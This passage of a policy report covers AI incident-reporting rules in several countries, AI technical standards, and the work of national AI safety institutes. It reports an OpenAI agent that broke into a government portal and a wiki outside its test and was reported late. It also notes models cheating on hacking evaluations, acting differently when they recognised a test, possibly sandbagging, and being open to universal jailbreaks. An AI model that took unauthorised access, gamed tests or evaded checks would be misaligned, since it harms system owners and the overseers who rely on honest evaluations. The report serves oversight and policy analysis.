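A bigger weakness is that the developer has to notice an incident before it can report it. Outside researchers found the takeover of the wiki, which OpenAI and the AI Office had both missed.

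### The rules in other countries

In Great Britain, manufacturers of medical devices, including software that detects tumours, must report serious incidents to the MHRA within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity. The EU's deadlines are similar. Outside medicine there is no general duty to report harm from AI, so an employer with a biased hiring tool does not have to report it to anyone. Some broader reporting rules can still apply. Organisations must tell the ICO within 72 hours about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, and a bank must tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

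In China, a company whose generative AI service produces unlawful content must correct the problem and report it to the authorities. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report cybersecurity incidents within one hour and most other network operators to report them within four. This duty applies only above certain thresholds, such as a leak of data on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The rules cover software defects as well as attacks, so a malfunctioning AI system could trigger a report if it did enough damage.

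South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the government the results of their safety work. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, and in January the government thought these requirements covered no model. An older law requires online service companies to report intrusions into their own systems within 24 hours.

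Vietnam's AI law is closer to the EU's, but it puts duties on more people. When a serious incident happens, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and promptly report it. The law leaves the details to the government.

Japan, Singapore and India have no general duty to report harm from AI, but some of their rules on cyber incidents and system failures set short reporting deadlines. In Singapore, owners of critical information infrastructure must report a cyber incident within two hours, and banks must tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore about a severe system failure within one hour. India's directions of April 2022 require companies and public bodies to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to computer systems and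 attacks on AI systems.

| Rules | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider, or a deployer that can't reach it | Market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Developer | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | No |
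| Great Britain, medical devices | Serious incident | Manufacturer | MHRA | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, though safety notices to users are usually public |
| UK, personal data | Breach that puts people at risk | Organisation in control of the data | ICO | 72 hours | No |
| China, generative AI | Unlawful content | Service provider | Competent authorities | No fixed limit | No |
| China, networks | Cybersecurity incident above a threshold | Network operator | Usually the provincial CAC | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | No |
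| South Korea, largest models | Safety incidents, as part of wider safety reporting | Developer | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for a single incident | No |
| Vietnam | Serious incident | Developer, provider, deployer or user | Competent authority | Promptly | Not clear |
| Japan, personal data | Serious leak | Business that handles the data | Personal Information Protection Commission | About 3 to 5 days, then a full report | No |
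| Singapore, critical infrastructure | Cyber incident | Owner | Cyber Security Agency | 2 hours | No |
| India | Listed cyber incidents | Company or public body that notices | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity response team | 6 hours | No |

The shortest deadlines are all in cybersecurity law. These rules apply when an AI system leaks data or disables a network, but not when its faulty scores lead a bank to refuse good borrowers.

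### Would any of these rules have made OpenAI report sooner?

Suppose the agent had broken into the same kind of portal in each of these jurisdictions, and OpenAI had found out on 12 August.

Most of the cybersecurity rules would not have helped, because they put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems were breached, and that organisation didn't know about the breach. Singapore's two-hour reporting period, for instance, would have started only once somebody read OpenAI's email, and only if the portal counted as critical infrastructure. The data protection rules would not have helped either, because the agent took no personal information. South Korea's duty on large models has no deadline. Vietnam's law might cover the breach, but OpenAI could argue that it had never supplied this internal agent to anyone in Vietnam.

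The EU's rules on general-purpose models put the reporting duty on the party that knew of the breach. They apply to developers that place models on the EU market, including those based elsewhere, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have been 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email.

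OpenAI would have had two decent defences. The breach did little damage, so it may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The agent was also internal, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that it's unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. The Medicare agent was looking for data on a real government's websites, so it would be hard to argue that its test was contained.

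Even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Article 55 does not require a developer whose agent enters someone's computer to tell the owner, and the AI Office has no clear duty to warn a government outside the EU. According to Uuk, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

India's six-hour reporting rule may be the strictest for this case, although it wasn't written for runaway AI agents. It covers unauthorised access that a company notices, and its wording doesn't clearly limit the duty to the company's own systems. If an Indian court applied it to break-ins at other companies, OpenAI would have had to report this one within six hours of finding out. Nobody seems to have tested this reading on a developer whose own software broke in.

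None of the rules would clearly have required an earlier report, though the EU's and India's come closest. A better rule would require a developer that learns its agent has entered someone's system without permission to tell the owner and a named public body within a few days, whether or not the agent did any damage. A break-in is much easier to recognise than "serious harm to property", and the system's owner can judge better than the developer how much it matters. Companies might still object that regulators would receive too many trivial reports.

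### Why news reports can't give a rate of harm

Regulators don't publish most of the reports they receive, so the public learns about harm from AI largely through the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find news articles about such harm and group them by event. It also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

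In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make incidents comparable between countries. It has 29 items, such as the date, the kind of harm, the people affected and the system's purpose. Governments don't have to use the framework, but anyone who does must complete seven of the items. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) states that the European Commission wants its approach to align with both the framework and the OECD's AI incidents monitor. That would be useful because a discriminatory loan refusal in France and one in Japan would at least be recorded in the same category.

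A common form doesn't make the monitor's counts complete, however. The number of incidents in the press depends on three things:

incidents in the press = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that the press reports

Take some invented figures for automated lending decisions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Wrongful refusals per 10,000 decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
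| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that the press reports | 2% | 4% |
| Incidents in the press | 20 | 40 |

The press count doubled even though the risk per decision halved. Calculating that risk requires the number of decisions and a reasonably complete count of the wrongful ones, and newspapers have neither. The lenders know how many decisions they made and could estimate how many were wrongful by having people check a random sample of refusals.

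Journalists also report some harms far more readily than others. A chatbot that insults a celebrity can make the news in a dozen countries, and the OECD's software can find those articles if they are in a language it reads. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 60 women is less likely to be reported, because each woman receives what looks like an ordinary rejection email. Press coverage can also come late. A count of AI break-ins at Australian government agencies based on press coverage at the end of June 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach.

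## What do technical standards measure, and what does it prove to meet them?

A count of wrongful loan refusals is useful only if lenders agree on what makes a refusal wrongful and how to check for it. Technical standards can provide that agreement. Committees of experts write them, usually at private standards bodies.

### How a private document gains legal force

The European Commission starts the process with a formal request to the European standards bodies. In May 2023 it sent one on AI to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical equipment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Anyone with an interest can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body, and the national bodies then vote on the final text.

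The European Commission then reviews the standard. Its checklist covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only this step, known as citation, creates the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a high-risk system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

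A provider that followed a standard on data quality would still have to show that its system keeps proper logs. Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can order changes to a fully compliant system if it finds that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer can't defend a discriminatory shortlist in court merely by pointing out that the vendor followed a European standard on AI.

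### Missed deadlines and the first citation

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the AI standards. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of each draft and how the drafts fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament.

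In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures and aimed to deliver by the end of 2026. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that they can now publish a draft after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage, without a second vote. This saves time but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management, meaning a company's internal system of responsibilities, procedures and records. The draft came out on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text in June 2026 and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, so meeting the standard gives a presumption of conformity. But the presumption covers only Article 17, which requires providers of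 high-risk systems to have a quality management system and won't apply before December 2027.

EN 18286 deals with internal procedures, though CEN-CENELEC claims in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". Article 17 requires written procedures for areas including testing, data management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. An auditor can check that a provider has a testing procedure and follows it, but how well the system performs in the tests is covered by other standards. Those were still in development in October, and few are likely to meet the end-of-year target.

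### What the other drafts cover

Each remaining draft has to turn a short passage of the AI Act into instructions an engineer can follow. The wording can still change, so the table gives the legal duty behind each draft.

| Subject | What the Act requires of the provider |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance |
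| Bias | Look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them |
| Data quality | Use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use |
| Logging | Make the system record relevant events automatically |
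| Human oversight | Design the system so that the person in charge can understand its limits, notice faults, overrule it and stop it |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes risk management under the draft standard as a continuous process over a system's whole life. The provider of an AI agent would also have to take the agent's autonomy into account, including which actions it may carry out alone and which need a person. The draft standard on datasets includes the draft on bias as a binding part, so a provider couldn't comply with the dataset standard without also following the one on bias.

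For most of these duties, the provider decides how much is enough. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, picks the accuracy metric, sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Standards for particular uses could limit these choices, but few are being developed. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) mentions two technical reports in preparation, on accuracy in computer vision and in language tasks. Neither would help much with a system that scores borrowers from a table of figures.

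The shortage of specific standards is partly deliberate. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, prefers a few requirements that apply to every kind of AI system, with rules for individual sectors only where strictly necessary. This keeps the work manageable, but a requirement that must cover AI in both lifts and lending can hardly include a numerical threshold.

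The Commission's request also leaves out the deployers' duties in Article 26. No European standard now in development would specify that an employer should calculate its selection ratio, or how often.

### A certificate for a bad system

Two international standards illustrate the difference between managing AI and measuring it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard for organisations that develop or use AI. To meet it, an organisation writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, sets objectives, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A certification body can then inspect this work and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, is a measurement standard. It sets out how to test a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) and which figures to calculate from the results.

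Suppose a company sells software that detects cheating in online exams, a high-risk use under the AI Act. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 students, 20 of whom cheated, the software flags 16 students, 8 of them cheats and 8 of them innocent. It correctly leaves the other 972 innocent students unflagged.

Accuracy (share of all students it judged correctly) = (8 + 972) ÷ 1,000 = 98%

Precision (share of flagged students who had cheated) = 8 ÷ 16 = 50%

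Recall (share of cheats it caught) = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company set itself a target of at least 95% accuracy. It measures accuracy every quarter, managers review the results, and the auditor finds the records in order, so the company could honestly earn its certificate. Yet half of the students the software flags are innocent, and it misses most of the cheats. Software that never flagged anyone would also have been 98% accurate.

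A good auditor might ask why the company chose such an easy target, and whether its risk assessment covered false accusations. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no figure that the auditor could require the company to meet.

A test that followed ISO/IEC TS 4213 would have exposed the problem, because the standard covers precision and recall as well as accuracy. But it sets no minimum for any of them, so the company could follow the standard fully, report a precision of 50% and keep selling the software.

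It could also change how suspicious a student's behaviour must be before the software flags it:

| Setting | Cheats caught, out of 20 | Innocent students accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 0 | 98.4% |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 98.0% |
| Strict | 16 | 24 | 97.2% |

Accuracy barely changes between the settings, but the number of innocent students accused rises from none to 24. A measurement standard can make two companies count these students the same way. The best setting depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent student compared with letting a cheat pass, which no test can determine. This is one reason few AI standards contain pass marks. China's chatbot standard does, but the government had already decided which answers were unacceptable.

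The company could sell the software without showing these figures to anyone outside. Under Article 43, providers of exam and hiring software assess their own conformity, while makers of many medical devices need an outside body to assess theirs.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't count in the EU

CEN can adopt international standards, so adopting ISO/IEC 42001 might have saved JTC 21 much work. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act have different concepts of risk and different objectives. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the standard didn't fully match the Act.

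ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For example, if an innocent student accepts a failed exam without complaining, the software company loses very little, but the student suffers the full harm. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so the gap is narrower than the two definitions suggest. Still, the Commission was right to be strict, because a presumption of conformity would have let a company use a certificate based largely on its own goals to prove compliance with a law about harm to people.

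An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act, but it can still help the company win customers, and much of the paperwork would also be useful for EN 18286.

### Measurement and certification by other public bodies

The JRC helps the AI Office review the draft standards and took part in the February 2025 review. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, in cooperation with measurement institutes and others. This could eventually give providers common tests for particular tasks, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to use them.

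Britain has no AI law that rewards companies for following standards, so its public bodies mostly help companies find and use them. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory have run the AI Standards Hub since 2022. It offers a catalogue of AI standards and training in how to apply them. BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, and its *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the new standard to British companies in July.

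The work on AI at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, includes the uncertainty of test results, which companies often don't report. The exam software's precision of 50% is based on only 16 flagged students. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%, so anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the students it flags could be innocent. A pass mark for precision would mean little without a rule on how many students the test must include.

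The UK government has also tried to build a market for AI assurance by outside firms. In its roadmap of September 2025, it promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics for assessors. Certifying or registering assessors could follow. Starting with assessors' competence makes sense while the standards are immature, but even a competent assessor needs some basis for deciding whether 50% precision is a failure.

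South Korea links voluntary certification to public purchasing. Under Article 30 of the AI Basic Act, companies that offer high-impact AI must try to have it verified or certified beforehand, and public agencies must give priority to products that have been. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, already certifies the trustworthiness of AI systems. Vendors that want government customers therefore have more reason to apply than those that sell only to private employers.

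Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2025, and companies can seek certification from private bodies. AIST, a public research institute, has published guidelines on the quality of machine learning since 2020. Under these guidelines, developers should decide early whether a performance or fairness target is essential for the product or only something to aim for. If the maker of the exam software had declared a precision target essential, it would still have chosen the number itself, but it could not easily have excused missing it later.

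### Should private bodies settle questions about rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that the drafting should be public because the EU's Court of Justice had in 2016 treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and had in 2024 found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and name its experts' employers, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work.

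If JTC 21 wrote a standard that allowed the exam software one false accusation for every cheat it caught, it would be deciding how much injustice students must put up with. Students could comment on the draft at the public enquiry, but they couldn't find out who had proposed the ratio or who paid that person.

The Commission replied that standards need industry's expertise, and that companies are their main users. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. It also refuses to release minutes and drafts, saying this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and the Commission has reviewed it by then. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation.

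On the claim about large companies, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, a trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group.

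The questionnaire is weak evidence, because the public can't access the platform that holds its results. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on who takes part, and the membership list doesn't show employers. An "independent" expert could be a consultant to a technology company, and the campaigners want consultants to disclose such clients. Attendance is also expensive. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants, but that has to cover its work on all standards, and AI is a small part of that work.

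European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made non-binding suggestions.

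The Commission's review guards better against sloppy drafting than against contested choices. Officials check that a standard matches the law and that its tests work, but the Commission says it may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. In the exam example, the number of innocent students accused would be technical content.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself instead of relying on standards committees, and these give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Committees could sensibly define how companies count false accusations, while the Commission, which answers to Parliament and consults the member states, could set the maximum for exams, benefits and other uses where mistakes do serious harm.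 Without such limits, each software company decides for itself how many false accusations to accept. Setting them would be slow, and officials would have to defend in public the number of innocent students they allowed to be accused.

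## What do the national AI safety institutes test, and what happens after release?

Standards committees write methods for measuring AI systems, and AI safety institutes do the measuring. The institutes mostly test general-purpose models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, so they don't usually test for harms like exam software wrongly accusing students. Britain's institute has published detailed results, including some on how people use AI after release.

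### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. In 2025 its funding was about £66 million a year, and it had more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards.

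The institute tests models through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further), so it may miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

Its simplest tests are sets of questions that software grades. In harder tests, a model has to write a laboratory procedure or break into a simulated computer network. Experts also pose as attackers and write prompts to get past models' safeguards. Some studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

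By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. It had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of results for the public.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
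| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | 60% above it in 2025 |
| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

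Experts scored 38% on the biology questions. The best model scored 60% higher, or about 61%, so it still got many questions wrong. The self-copying tasks were much simpler than real self-copying would be, and models did worst at the later steps.

One of the studies with human participants is more informative about danger than the question sets. People without scientific training tried to write a procedure for recovering a virus, and those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be 4.7 × 0.25 = 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%. The confidence interval for the ratio, 2.8 to 7.9, would give a range of 41% to 66%. Someone who can write a feasible procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

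Safeguards have improved, but the institute found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. The difficulty depended on how much work the developer had put into defending the model, and companies had defended some models and subjects far better than others. A company building on a model therefore can't assume that the newest one is the safest.

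### How quickly the results age

In the 2025 report, models rarely got past the early stages of a simulated network attack. By early May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. In 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2026, it reported that the pace had increased, with the length doubling every few months.

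Dangerous abilities also reach open-weight models, which anyone can download, sooner than they used to. In July 2026 the institute found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, but can't recall an open-weight model from people who have already copied it.

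Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. The institute found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July, which could make a model look more skilled than it is. It also showed that standard tests limit an agent's computing power, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Models might also underperform on purpose. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning about doing this and found none, though a few models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently.

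### What it measures after release

The institute devotes a smaller part of its work to studying people. In its persuasion experiments, participants discussed political issues with a chatbot, and researchers compared the change in their views with that of a control group. Larger models persuaded people more, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments test how well chatbots can persuade people, but they don't show how often chatbots change people's minds in everyday use, where few users ask for a political argument.

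The institute also surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters about the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. In randomised trials, using a chatbot and searching the internet increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount. Internet search is the right comparison because most of these voters would otherwise have used it. The institute notes that other studies have reached different conclusions.

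In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Researchers also found that during an outage of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, posts on an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly rate. Many people described anxiety, disturbed sleep or other symptoms of withdrawal.

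An outage is a useful way to study dependence because it takes the chatbot away from everyone at once. But the people who post are probably the most upset. The forum had about 2.5 million members and normally about 33 posts an hour, so a thirtyfold rise is roughly 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. The institute has also run randomised trials on emotional reliance, which are better suited to showing whether a chatbot causes dependence, but the 2025 report gives results only from the survey and the forum.

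The institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents by how much they let an agent do, and found that new ones increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions such as transferring assets. In 2026 it published a larger analysis of 177,000 agent tools. Public listings show what an agent could do with a tool, but not whether anyone lost money. In February 2026 the institute also published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks.

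None of this follows a particular deployer's customers, whose records the institute has no right to see.

### Institutes in Asia and the EU

Japan, Singapore and South Korea set up their institutes in 2024, with South Korea's following in November. India announced one in January 2025, and in February a Chinese association presented itself as China's counterpart to these institutes. The EU gave the role to its AI Office.

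| Body | Mandate | Size or funding | Published evaluations | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and advise government | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Trends report, tests of named models, studies of users | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Develop ways to test AI, within a government IT agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to double | Guides to evaluation and adversarial testing, joint exercises | None |
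| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Study and evaluate AI risks, within a state research institute | Planned at launch for about 30 staff | Joint exercises | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research safety and testing, within a university centre | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | Joint exercises, several of which it helped lead | None |
| India AI Safety Institute | Coordinate safety research at universities and other bodies | Spread across its partners | Research projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes | None |
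| China AI Safety and Development Association | Bring together Chinese laboratories and represent them abroad | Works through its members | Members publish their own, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory | None |
| EU AI Office | Supervise general-purpose models | 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026 | Joint exercises | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines |

In some countries, another body holds the powers that the institute lacks, so the gaps in the table matter less than they appear to. In China, the Cyberspace Administration decides whether a public chatbot can launch. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act, which also gives the Korean institute its legal basis. The British institute is unusual because it has plenty of expertise but no regulator of advanced models that can act on its findings.

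Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can order a developer to cooperate, but its safety team is much smaller than the institute's technical staff and also has to supervise more than 30 companies.

### A network with a new name

Few governments have the resources to retest every model on their own, and their results would probably differ if they did. In November 2024, several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. India and China were not among the founders.

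In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network now concentrates on the science behind evaluation. Governments with different policies can share this aim, which is narrower than agreeing on which models are safe.

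The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and released *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide whose first step is deciding what an evaluation is for. The guide builds on joint exercises in which several institutes tried to run the same tests.

### One test in ten languages

The second of these exercises, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

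The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The exercise worked like this:

1. The teams translated a common set of prompts, producing more than 6,000 new ones. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
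2. They put the prompts to both models in each language.
3. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the language graded them too.
4. The teams compared the results across languages, types of harm and graders.

The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. Human and automated graders also sometimes disagreed about the same answer, more often in some languages than in others. The teams concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for automated graders and clearer guidelines for human ones.

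A vague guideline can do a lot of damage. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers in Korean and 1,000 in Malay, and behaves identically in both. (These figures are invented.)

| Type of answer | Number in each language | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 880 | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal followed by some of the help requested | 80 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Full help | 40 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
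| Share graded safe | | 88% | 96% |

If the Korean team were strict and the Malay team lenient, the model would look eight percentage points safer in Malay. A government that relied on this comparison might press the developer to fix a problem in Korean that didn't exist.

In the first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, participants documented their methods so that they could discuss how differences in those methods affected the results. They ran the tests on both Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). The United States helped lead the first exercise but does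 not appear among the participants in the other two.

The language exercise is useful to deployers, although none took part. It gives a Kenyan hospital, for example, good reason to check its chatbot separately in Kiswahili. The hospital would still have to find out whether patients who wrote in Kiswahili got worse advice and what happened to those patients.

### Access by consent

In May 2026, a British minister praised the AI Security Institute as one of the only laboratories in the world that had engaged with all the leading developers before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief, which publishes parliamentary debates. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared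 the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't take privileged access for granted and should do more than test models before release. They suggest that it help set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. An accreditation body could then certify those firms.

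Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as a customer, and it can download an open-weight model without asking the developer. It can therefore find problems even after a developer has refused early access, but by then millions of people may be using the model. It would also have to test the model with its public safeguards in place, which makes it harder to learn what the model could do without them.

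Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, one of the institute's tests affected a real software project, and the institute has since tightened security in its test environments.

Parliament has also had trouble with access. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had received no confirmation until that week. On 13 October the institute gave evidence to the committee, which had by then been renamed, along with officials and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

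### Ten gaps

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute judged a model too dangerous to release, the developer could legally release it anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules:

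1. No definition of acceptable harms or of how much risk is too much
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of safety claims
4. Too few controls on training, containment and developers' own use of models before release
5. No requirement to provide evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
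8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee recommends combining several approaches, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights with remedies for individuals. Most of the ten gaps concern what developers do before or at release, and only incident reporting and liability deal directly with what happens afterwards. Even if all ten gaps were closed, an employer might still not have to count how many women its hiring tool rejects.

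### Should the tester also regulate?

Because of the second and seventh gaps, a government might be tempted to turn the institute into a regulator that could demand a model, test it and block its release. This would be simple, and the same people who understood a danger could act on it.

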